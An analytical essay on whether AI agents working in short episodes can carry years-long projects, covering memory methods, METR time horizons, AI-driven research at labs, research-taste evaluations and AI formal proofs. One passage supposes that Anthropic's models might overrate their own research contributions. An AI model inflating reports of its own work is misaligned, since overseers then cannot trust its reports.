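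These tasks are all short compared with research. GLM-4.7-Flash needed only about one compaction per repair. Nobody has run a controlled comparison over the hundreds or thousands of compactions that a long program would need, and the losses may build up in ways that can't be seen after a single compaction.

### Training a model on its own experience

*Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with no memory, agents with summaries, agents with searchable notes and agents whose weights changed as they worked. Whenever the context filled up, an agent in the last group wrote questions and answers about what it had just learned. The program trained a small set of extra weights on them and then erased the text from the context. These agents consistently did better than those with summaries or searchable notes on tasks that included long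 conversations and web searches with several goals.

The models in this experiment had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and models that small may be a poor guide to how larger ones handle long projects. *ACM* found that on hard agent tasks, the choice of memory system made a measurable difference only if the model was strong enough to sustain a long run.

How the weights change also matters. *PEAM* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of 11 long tasks in Minecraft. Agents without memory succeeded in 6% of attempts. Retraining the whole model on past experience raised this to 42%, and training one small add-on raised it to 48%. *PEAM*'s method, which keeps separate add-ons so that new lessons don't overwrite old ones, reached 70%. With only 33 attempts per method, the gaps between the trained versions are uncertain, but all did far better than the agents without memory.

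Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, measured how much of what a model can do with a text in front of it survives when the text is gone. They call this the consolidation rate:

`consolidation rate = (score after training − original score) / (score with the text − original score)`

Suppose a model answers 20% of questions about an unfamiliar program correctly, 80% with the manual in its context, and 70% without the manual after training. Training has then recovered 50 of the 60 percentage points that the manual added, a recovery rate of 83%. Zhang and colleagues taught a 14-billion-parameter model 50 new facts, one after another, and reached a recovery rate of 88.9%. The model also kept 99.8% of its performance on other questions. AlphaEdit, an older editing method, recovered only about 23%.

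In this test, changing the weights worked slightly less well than leaving the text in the context, but the weights take up no space in the window. To produce the training material, the model has to imagine questions that might come up later and answer them while it still has the text. Training therefore still requires deciding in advance what will matter, as Ren's agents had to when they chose which questions and answers to write before the text disappeared.

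Fifty updates are also few for a project that lasts years. In a 2026 podcast conversation with Patel, Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said that models begin to lose their general abilities after several hundred small updates with the usual methods. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that O'Neill also said reinforcement learning, which trains a model on whether its attempts succeed, preserves those abilities better but adds little new knowledge. Another guest, Beren Millidge, said that this is why companies eventually train a new base model instead of continuing to update the old one.

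Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls this forgetting "totally curable" with methods he and his colleagues have developed. He co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, so he has a stake in being right. *Position* (2026), a paper on how agents should learn, proposes using all three carriers. New experience would first stay in the context, then move to a long-term store of notes, and only occasionally change the weights.

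### Does knowledge have to be in the weights?

Byrnes argued in the discussion of *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that a model can do things with knowledge in its weights that it can't do with knowledge in its context. He pointed out that no text could make GPT-2 as capable as its successor, GPT-3. If the concepts he developed for his lidar work are like GPT-3's knowledge, then a fresh copy could read a perfect description of them and still be unable to use them fluently.

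It's hard to draw conclusions from GPT-3 because it also has more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and a text can't add parameters. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a model that does badly because it lacks information and one that does badly even with the information in front of it. GPT-2 probably has the second problem with most of what GPT-3 can do. Two copies of one model are the same size, so the relevant comparison for a handover changes only where the knowledge is. The results with 50 facts go slightly against Byrnes, while those of Ren and colleagues partly support him, since changed weights beat summaries and searchable notes. But Ren and colleagues compared the weights with a selection from the record, so they didn't show that weights can do something a full transcript can't.

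Byrnes was mainly concerned with webs of new concepts that take months to build, and none of these experiments tested that. He didn't think every long task would be hard for a model, and he expected models to be able to summarize a 10,000-page book fairly soon, although that takes a person a month. Ngo replied that an expert who spent a month on the summary would also build a rich web of concepts, so he expected it to be much longer before AI could write one of the same quality.

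Greenblatt thought that models were already far better than people at taking in a clearly written situation, and that they might soon also be better at leaving notes for each other. The training results of Li and colleagues fit this forecast, at least for tasks that need a few compactions. In another online discussion, a software engineer imagined losing all long-term memory every night and keeping only a million words of notes, and guessed that they could still make a lot of progress on a large, vaguely defined job. The engineer held this intuition weakly and has never had to test it, but it illustrates how much a large context window could hold if used well.

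### Patel's video editor

Patel's 2025 essay made the best-known case that notes are not enough. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and draft essays for his podcast. They did a mediocre job and didn't improve with practice the way his human editors had. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving written instructions to the next, so that nobody would learn to play however good the instructions became.

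He also noticed that models did learn within a session. When he and a model wrote an essay together, its first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote those paragraphs and explained what was wrong, its suggestions became good, but that understanding was gone when the session ended. This suggests that the model picked up some of his taste just by reading his corrections, and lost it because the text disappeared. A fresh copy with the full transcript would be better off than the next saxophone student, because it could continue from where the last copy stopped.

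How much a model can hand over to a fresh copy depends on how much text the job produces. If Patel gave an editor 500 words of feedback every working day for six months, the total would be about 65,000 words, which fits easily in a large context window. But his editors also learned by watching hundreds of hours of video and noticing small things that nobody had told them. The video would not fit, and somebody would have to notice those small things before they could be written into notes.

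Greenblatt replied that people seem to learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is also how reinforcement learning works. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples to learn the same thing, but these are differences of degree that are already shrinking. He also thought something other than this gap was holding up most useful work, since models that failed at three-hour programming tasks in 2025 were usually just confused.

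In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, estimated that this would happen by the end of 2028. He expected AI to speed up AI research first, and the faster research to then solve on-the-job learning.

By November 2026, Patel had come to accept a similar argument. Patel (2026) predicts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics convinced him that models can go very far on problems with clear goals and checkable answers. He thinks much of AI research is like this, because a laboratory can measure whether a new training method works without a theory of why it works.

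Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says that models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor". But he no longer thinks this will hold back AI research. He now expects models that can't learn on the job to do enough of that research to produce successors that can. This requires AI research to consist largely of problems that a model can solve without having worked on the project for long, and Patel's main evidence for that comes from another field.

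## How far have AI agents carried software and AI research in short episodes?

In early 2026, Greenblatt tested how much of a very large project AI agents could do almost on their own. He wrote a program that splits a job among many runs of a model, and gave it two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years and one hard problem in AI research. According to his Redwood Research post, the agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on the software. On the research problem, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week.

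Greenblatt did not reveal what the projects were. In one, the agents' program came close to beating a large closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The other program looked likely to end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind. The code quality was low. The extremes of his estimates imply that the agents did between about 1% and a third of the work such a project needs.

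He had spent an hour or two writing instructions about goals, measurements and tools. During the runs, he sometimes had to remind the agents which measurements mattered most, tell them to keep going when they treated the work as finished, and get them to clean up their code.

### Tests instead of memory

Greenblatt attributes the software results mainly to the agents' ability to check their own work easily. They wrote tests, ran them, fixed something that failed, and ran the tests again. A fresh copy of the model doesn't need a record of last month's work, because the tests show what is broken now. A later copy can use a failing test to find and fix an earlier copy's mistake, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. Having several copies write tests separately also makes one copy's misunderstanding less likely to affect all the tests.

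A test can preserve a lesson after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. In the imaginary planet simulation, the summary left out why the program had to use 64-bit numbers. If the agent had added a test that runs 200,000 steps and checks the total energy, any later copy that switched to 32-bit numbers would have seen the test fail. But the agent would have had to realize this was worth testing, and if the test took nine hours, later copies would probably run it rarely.

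Easy checking helps both during training and when the model works on a project. To separate these effects, Greenblatt distinguished tasks that agents can check themselves, tasks that only the company can check during training, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thought performance dropped much more between the first group and the second than between the second and the third. If he is right, the agents got so far on the software mainly because they could test it as they went, and less because they had been trained on similar tasks.

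For easily checked software jobs that need few new ideas, he estimated that the best public models in March 2026 had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, when he had expected only about four times. He also expected the horizon on these jobs to grow faster and faster. Once an agent can reliably notice and repair its own mistakes, a longer job takes more work but is hardly any harder.

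Agents seemed especially good at rebuilding existing programs, where the original shows what the copy should do. Greenblatt expected faster progress partly because of then-unpublished results on such rebuilding from METR and Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress. He thought agents would do even better with improved instructions and supporting software.

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports on 100 scientific coding tasks in which agents started with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it before it was run on hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts' solutions on 86 of the tasks.

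Much of AI research is harder to check. Greenblatt thought agents could cheaply test a faster version of a model design by comparing it at small scale with a slow version known to be correct. They could also test internal tools and, if a good benchmark exists, different ways of prompting a model. But many changes to a full training run require an expensive run to test. Other research takes judgment to come up with the idea, set up the experiment or interpret the result. This is a problem for Patel's argument that models will soon succeed at AI research as they have at mathematics, since a clear goal doesn't help much if measuring progress is very expensive.

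### Why reliable success covers much shorter jobs

Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, agents would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on easily checked software jobs, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. In the online discussion, a commenter pointed out that this gap is too wide for the simplest explanation. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk λ of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. Its chance of completing a job of t hours is then

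`p(success) = e^(−λt)`

The probability of success falls to 90% when t = 0.105/λ and to 50% when t = 0.693/λ, so the 50% horizon is always about 6.6 times the 90% horizon. An agent with a 90% horizon of one working day would have a 50% horizon of less than seven working days.

The commenter suggested that some jobs instead contain a trap, meaning a step where the agent fails because it needs a new idea or good judgment. Longer jobs would be only slightly more likely to contain one. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of one-day jobs contain a trap, and that the share rises by 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in length. If agents complete every job without a trap, their 90% horizon is one day and their 50% horizon is about 460 working days, or nearly two years. Greenblatt agreed that some of the jobs he had in mind contain a part that tends to be hard for AI models.

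METR's data fit this explanation. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of METR's tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. In METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, the 50% horizon was 14.5 hours and the 80% horizon was just over one hour. The 50% horizon was therefore nearly 14 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas a constant risk of failure per hour would make it about 3 times as long.

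When copies of an agent work one after another, a problem that gets the agent stuck is worse than a random slip. The next copy can repair a slip, but it has the same training as its predecessor and is likely to get stuck in the same place. When a person is replaced, the new person at least thinks differently.

### A compiler with no long-serving programmer

The best-known public example is a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. It can compile programs as large as the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Greenblatt thought it would have taken one person roughly a year. A skeptical reader estimated a month or more, and cited a comparison in which Claude's compiler was over 100,000 times slower than an ordinary one.

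The compiler also doesn't optimize programs to make them run faster, which Greenblatt thought was the hardest part of building a compiler. Its error messages are poor, and Claude did not build the assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program. Greenblatt replied to the reader that Anthropic had been open about the limitations and that nobody had claimed the compiler could replace a standard one.

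The compiler is also consistent with the other reading of Greenblatt's results, that such jobs have a decomposed horizon of only days. An existing compiler shows the right behavior for almost any test program, so each newcomer on a large team could fix one wrong case and leave. This matches Cotra's view that big software projects are mostly shorter tasks joined together. The compiler's defects are consistent with this reading too, because tests that check only whether a program gives the right answer won't catch slow programs or confusing error messages.

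The commenter who proposed this reading thought the same was true of finding security flaws, since many people can search different parts of a system and then follow up the most promising leads. He expected agents to do worse on jobs that a large team of newcomers couldn't share. Greenblatt thought it reasonably likely that the decomposed horizon for his projects was only a few days, and noted that his program worked mostly by dividing up the task.

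But Greenblatt was describing what agents did with computing budgets between 1% and 100% of what the work would cost if people did it, while his definition of the decomposed horizon allows a human team about 100 times the normal labor. An agent that succeeds on the smaller budget may lose much less at each handover than people would.

### METR's measurements reach a work week

Most of METR's tasks are much smaller jobs than building a compiler. The 50% horizons METR has measured on them have grown quickly:

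| Model | When METR published the figure | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4.9 hours (95% interval 2.7 to 10.4) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, corrected in March | about 12 hours (95% interval 5.3 to 66) |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about one work week |

The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about four times the lower end, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data. For Opus 4.6, the ratio is more than twelve. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. The suite contained 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

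With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. Later models were even harder to measure, and by May METR had put its warning on measurements above 16 hours.

METR published new figures in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the length of task the best models can complete was still doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours in February becomes 40 hours in August, so the work-week figure continues the trend. It also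 matches the upper end of Cotra's January forecast, which gave only a 20% chance of more than 40 hours by the end of 2026.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

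Equal jumps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. After METR (2026) expanded its task suite in January, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, but this may not hold for tasks that take a month or a year.

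### What happens inside the laboratories

Agents seem to have much shorter horizons on the work that researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, the company published success rates, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours.

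On the curve METR fitted in 2025, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would complete about seven out of eight four-hour tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at 80% reliability and found that those estimated from METR's measurements were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. In the spring, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap was only a factor of two or three for randomly selected tasks at AI companies.

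Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than benchmarks. Critics of his comparison pointed out that some of the delegated tasks may also have been impossible. Another reason could be that the agents lacked knowledge of the project. METR writes its tasks so that a newcomer has everything they need, while a researcher who delegates a two-hour job may leave out things that seem obvious after six months on the project. If missing knowledge were the main reason, longer memories or better notes would help a great deal.

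But success also varied a lot between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex jobs on the code that runs trained models. Either kind of work could require knowledge of the project, so these rates don't show how much that knowledge matters. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the institute expects of employees. Employees usually have both better judgment than the models and better knowledge of what colleagues want, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap.

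AI appears to do a growing share of research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it would be too high if those models overrated their own contributions.

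METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

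So agents that work in short episodes can probably speed up a research program a great deal, as Greenblatt had thought possible. But these programs also had people who stayed with them. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Someone who has followed a project for a year can remember why an approach failed and tell each new agent what to do, so an agent without a long memory can be very useful to them. Neither company has reported what happens to a program without such a person.

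### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

In March 2026, Greenblatt argued that AI would need research taste at least as good as that of top human experts to get more out of each expensive experiment than they do. He thought that was at least several years away at the current rate of progress. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) found that a model already used experiments more efficiently than the experts recruited for the study, at least on small projects.

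The eight tasks in TasteVal are open-ended problems from AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the programs, runs them and reports the results. A model therefore gains little as a Researcher from being good at programming.

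Each Researcher can use 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall. Experiments run one at a time, so the Researcher can learn from each before planning the next. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

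The main measure is how much computing each side needs to reach the same score s:

`compute multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach s / computing the model needs to reach s`

The multiplier compares how long an expert and the model take to reach the same score, s, which is the lower of their two final scores. If an expert finishes at a certain score after 40 hours and the model reaches that score after 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5's multiplier averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and each attempt cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

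The final scores improved more slowly. Measured against the experts and ignoring how much computing a model used, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration in 2026. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching a given result, but the best result they can reach with the whole budget has improved at the old pace. That best result may matter more to a research program that lasts years, because the program has to keep finding improvements after the easy ones are gone. Greenblatt's agents had trouble with this on a problem that people had already optimized well. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue.

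TasteVal also leaves out any benefit of having worked on a problem for years. The experts knew their fields and spent 4 to 16 hours reading before they began, but the tasks were new to them as well as to the models. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and gave everyone the problem to solve. The result shows that a model can match good researchers at planning experiments for a few days, a stronger result than completing a programming task with clear instructions. TasteVal didn't test whether a model could take over in the third year of a project and choose the next problem.

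### Is poor judgment a problem of memory?

Greenblatt noticed that many of the agents' mistakes were obvious even to a person who knew little about the current state of the project. He thought an agent could benefit a lot from 15 minutes of a person's advice each day, although agents weren't very good at using advice. Better records or a longer memory should help if agents judge badly because each one works on a project only briefly, but a person who spots a mistake without knowing the project's history isn't relying on a longer memory of it.

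He saw the same weakness when he tried to automate AI safety research. His agents could do fairly simple work that would have taken a person between a day and a few weeks, but poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. They made somewhat bad choices or thought a result was good when it wasn't. He often compensated by having them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of work of little value. That is possible when experiments need little compute, but an agent with only enough compute for three large training runs has to choose them well.

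Models also do worse than people on tests of judgment that involve no long project. Anthropic had AI safety researchers compare pairs of research proposals, then tested whether models preferred the same ones. Fable 5, another Claude model, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 77% Anthropic estimated for other researchers. The test had only 92 pairs, so Fable 5's score could easily be off by five points, but that isn't enough to explain the 17-point gap between the model and people.

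Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November update. Models also designed new evaluations for METR, but its researchers considered none of them useful. Missing knowledge may partly explain the failure to design useful evaluations, since METR's staff know which ones they have already tried and what they still need to find out. It can't explain the result on philosophical arguments as easily.

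*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what whole research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The comparison favors people, because many of the researchers must have started those projects in 2025 and already had unpublished results that the models couldn't see. The models could also have proposed better approaches that nobody tried.

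Greenblatt thinks that a model's judgment comes mostly from pretraining on a huge collection of text or from reinforcement learning in the same field, and that judgment carries over poorly between fields. On this view, a model that judges badly needs better training, and it could judge just as badly after a year on one project. People also develop judgment over many projects, so a scientist's good taste may owe more to twenty years in the field than to three years on the current problem. A new copy of a model keeps whatever general judgment its training gave it and loses only what the previous copy learned on the project.

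The most direct evidence on choosing the next step comes from real research sessions. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next step a model proposed with the one the human researcher had chosen. Judges preferred the model's step in 50% of cases with Claude Opus 4.7 and 60% with Claude Mythos. If the models had only the session's record, they did at least as well as a person who also remembered what hadn't been written down. However, a single session contains far less history than a research program, and choosing the next step is a much smaller decision than whether to give up an approach after eight months.

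## What do AI proofs show about years-long problems in mathematics?

Mathematics has the best-known examples of one person working on a single problem for years. Cotra allowed that a mathematician stuck on a hard conjecture might be an exception to her view of long projects, but Ngo thought even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem could probably be split up. In 2026, AI agents rewrote that proof in a form that computers can check, and a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

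Checking a known proof and finding a new one test different things, because agents that check a proof can follow steps somebody else has already chosen instead of having to discover them.

### What Wiles inherited

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote this claim in the margin of a book around 1637, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The proof is 129 pages long, and Bailey (2026) notes in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that it relies on many results other people had already published.

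The proof supposes that there is a solution with a prime exponent p and derives a contradiction. From such a solution one can write down the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ), which describes a very strange elliptic curve. Other mathematicians had shown that this curve could not be modular. Roughly, a curve is modular if counting its solutions prime by prime gives the coefficients of a highly symmetric function called a modular form. Wiles had to show that the curve would have to be modular. The references in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* show how much of the argument already existed:

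| Step | Who supplied it | Published |
|---|---|---|
| A solution would produce a strange elliptic curve | Frey, Serre | 1986–87 |
| The curve's symmetries at the prime p don't break into simpler pieces | Mazur | 1977–78 |
| Its symmetries at the prime 3 come from a modular form | Langlands, Tunnell | 1980–81 |
| The whole curve is therefore modular | Wiles, partly with Taylor | 1995 |
| In that case there would also be a modular form of a kind that doesn't exist | Ribet | 1990 |

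Wiles's own step took him about seven years of mostly secret work. He presented the proof in June 1993. According to Anthropic's account, several mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year trying to repair it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he realized that an approach he had discarded could fix the proof.

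The repair is good evidence for the value of a long memory. Someone replacing Wiles could have known about the discarded approach only if Wiles had recorded it, and would also have had to notice that the reason for discarding it no longer applied. But Taylor joined very late and still helped finish the proof, so a mathematician could contribute to the hardest part without spending eight years on it. He could also talk to Wiles, much as the Glasgow physicists could talk to Checkhov.

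### Eleven days and 29,511 theorems

In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic had Claude agents rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of an argument. A published proof leaves out steps that experts find obvious, but Lean requires all of them. Dozens of agents finished the rewrite in 11 days.

The only mathematics people wrote for the project was the one-line statement of the theorem. Tianyi Peng, who started the project, occasionally suggested a priority, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents could build on Mathlib, the main public library of Lean mathematics, and on two human projects that had covered parts of the proof.

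Several earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng had designed with collaborators at Columbia University. There, each theorem has its own card. An agent that can't prove a theorem directly can propose several smaller statements and prove that the theorem follows from them. Each smaller statement gets its own card, and other agents can ask the platform which cards are ready to work on. To prove the theorem from the smaller statements, an agent has to know what they are, but not how anyone will prove them.

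These cards closely resemble the stable units of Simon's watchmaker Hora. The agents produced about six billion tokens, enough to fill 6,000 context windows of a million tokens each. That is about 200,000 tokens for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof, including planning, reviews and failed attempts, so the output for an average theorem would fit in a single window. Anthropic thought the shared map of theorems particularly helped against what it called memory degradation. The agents still forgot things, but they could look up what remained to be done.

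The proof was only partly divided into pieces in advance. The agents followed a 1995 exposition of about 150 pages by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor, but had to write nearly all of the 29,511 statements themselves. They often misjudged how hard a piece would be. On the fifth morning, their shared plan still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it at 9:40 that evening. Earlier, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take days, until another noticed that it depended on Ribet's result, which the project had estimated would take months.

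On the tenth day, an agent took over a step that another agent had expected to take weeks and finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise". Naur thought a newcomer could not learn to notice this kind of resemblance from documents. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the agent still had the earlier proof in its context or found it by searching, so we can't tell how much memory helped.

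Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't identify false statements in advance, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before any agent tried to prove it. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued for one case instead of computing it. A second reviewer computed it and found a counterexample before any agent had relied on the lemma.

### What the short episodes cost

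Agents proved each card in isolation, so they often duplicated work. About 40% of the theorem statements in the proof files appear word for word in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Like group B's compiler, the proof passes its tests but is hard to maintain. It has 13 million lines of code, and 19% of the proof files needed individual repair when the team moved it to a slightly newer version of Lean.

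Another Anthropic experiment suggests that some of this waste was avoidable. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents and a newer model, in which no researcher steered the work. A lead agent divided the problem among the other 999. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third as many tokens and a seventh as much code as in the first run.

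This run had a big head start. People gave the agents 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas from the first run. The model was also better, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better planning. Still, the agents wrote about two million tokens each on average, enough to fill a million-token window twice, and did not lose track of the project as agents had in the early attempts.

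People had expected this work to take years. *Prove2Me* (2026), the paper that introduced the platform, notes that an earlier Lean project on a theorem by Peter Scholze took a community of mathematicians about 18 months. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has five years of funding for a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had promised only to reduce it to results known by the 1980s in that time. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, Buzzard confirmed that Anthropic's code checks out, but wrote that it follows the early literature and adds nothing mathematically. He still has to write the guide he promised human readers, and he is contributing general definitions to Mathlib, which the agents were not trying to do.

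### The longest proof ever written

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite collections of symmetries. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, and about 100 mathematicians shared the work over several decades. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of the proof after 24 days of work.

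People contributed more here than they did to Anthropic's first Fermat run. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents throughout and gave them a blueprint that divided the proof into about 100 milestones. The project credits 31 contributors by name.

| | Fermat, first run | Fermat, second run | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours | 24 days |
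| AI agents | Dozens | 1,000 | Dozens |
| Lines of Lean code | 13 million | About 1.9 million | 43.1 million |
| What people supplied | The theorem, the platform and occasional priorities | 60 statements, definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 proved lemmas | A blueprint and direction throughout |

In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in one published argument, which they avoided by taking a different route. So even checking a known proof can involve finding some new mathematics. Buzzard expects more such cases as papers are checked by computer, because some papers in number theory assume results that are "known to the experts" but not written down.

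All three runs support the view that a series of workers who each stay briefly can handle a project of almost any length once somebody has found the main steps. They are much weaker evidence about Wiles's seven years of work, because the agents started with the steps he spent those years looking for.

### Six weeks to the Riemann hypothesis

The distribution of the prime numbers depends on the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Nobody had a proof to follow, so the hypothesis is a much better test of whether short episodes can lead to a discovery.

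AI had made some progress on related problems before the proof. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude produced a result on the distribution of primes. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed, however, that nobody, human or AI, had come any closer to the hypothesis itself. On October 6, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. The most striking was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1.

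On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his letter in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and notes that its timeline runs from October 6 to November 16, just under six weeks.

The proof built on OpenAI's release, but it seems to have started from a less conspicuous argument than the quasi-Riemann proof. This argument proved less than another method already had, so a summary of the 377 results could easily have left it out. Alpöge praised OpenAI's taste in including the argument, which he recognized as a simple form of a method Sergei Stepanov had used on an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis.

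Stepanov's method shows that an equation has few solutions. Suppose it has N solutions, and we can build a function of degree D that equals zero at every one of them. A function of degree D has at most D zeros. If ours has a repeated zero at each solution, counting m times, then m · N can't be more than D, and so

`N ≤ D / m`

The degree D usually has to grow with m, but if it grows more slowly than m, a larger m gives a better bound. OpenAI's argument corresponded to m = 1. To do better, Alpöge needed something like repeated zeros. Mathematicians normally detect those by taking derivatives, but it is hard to say what the derivative of a whole number would be.

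Alpöge and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain had the same effect as repeating a zero once more. Claude then suggested that, for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have √X lifts, which means 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians.

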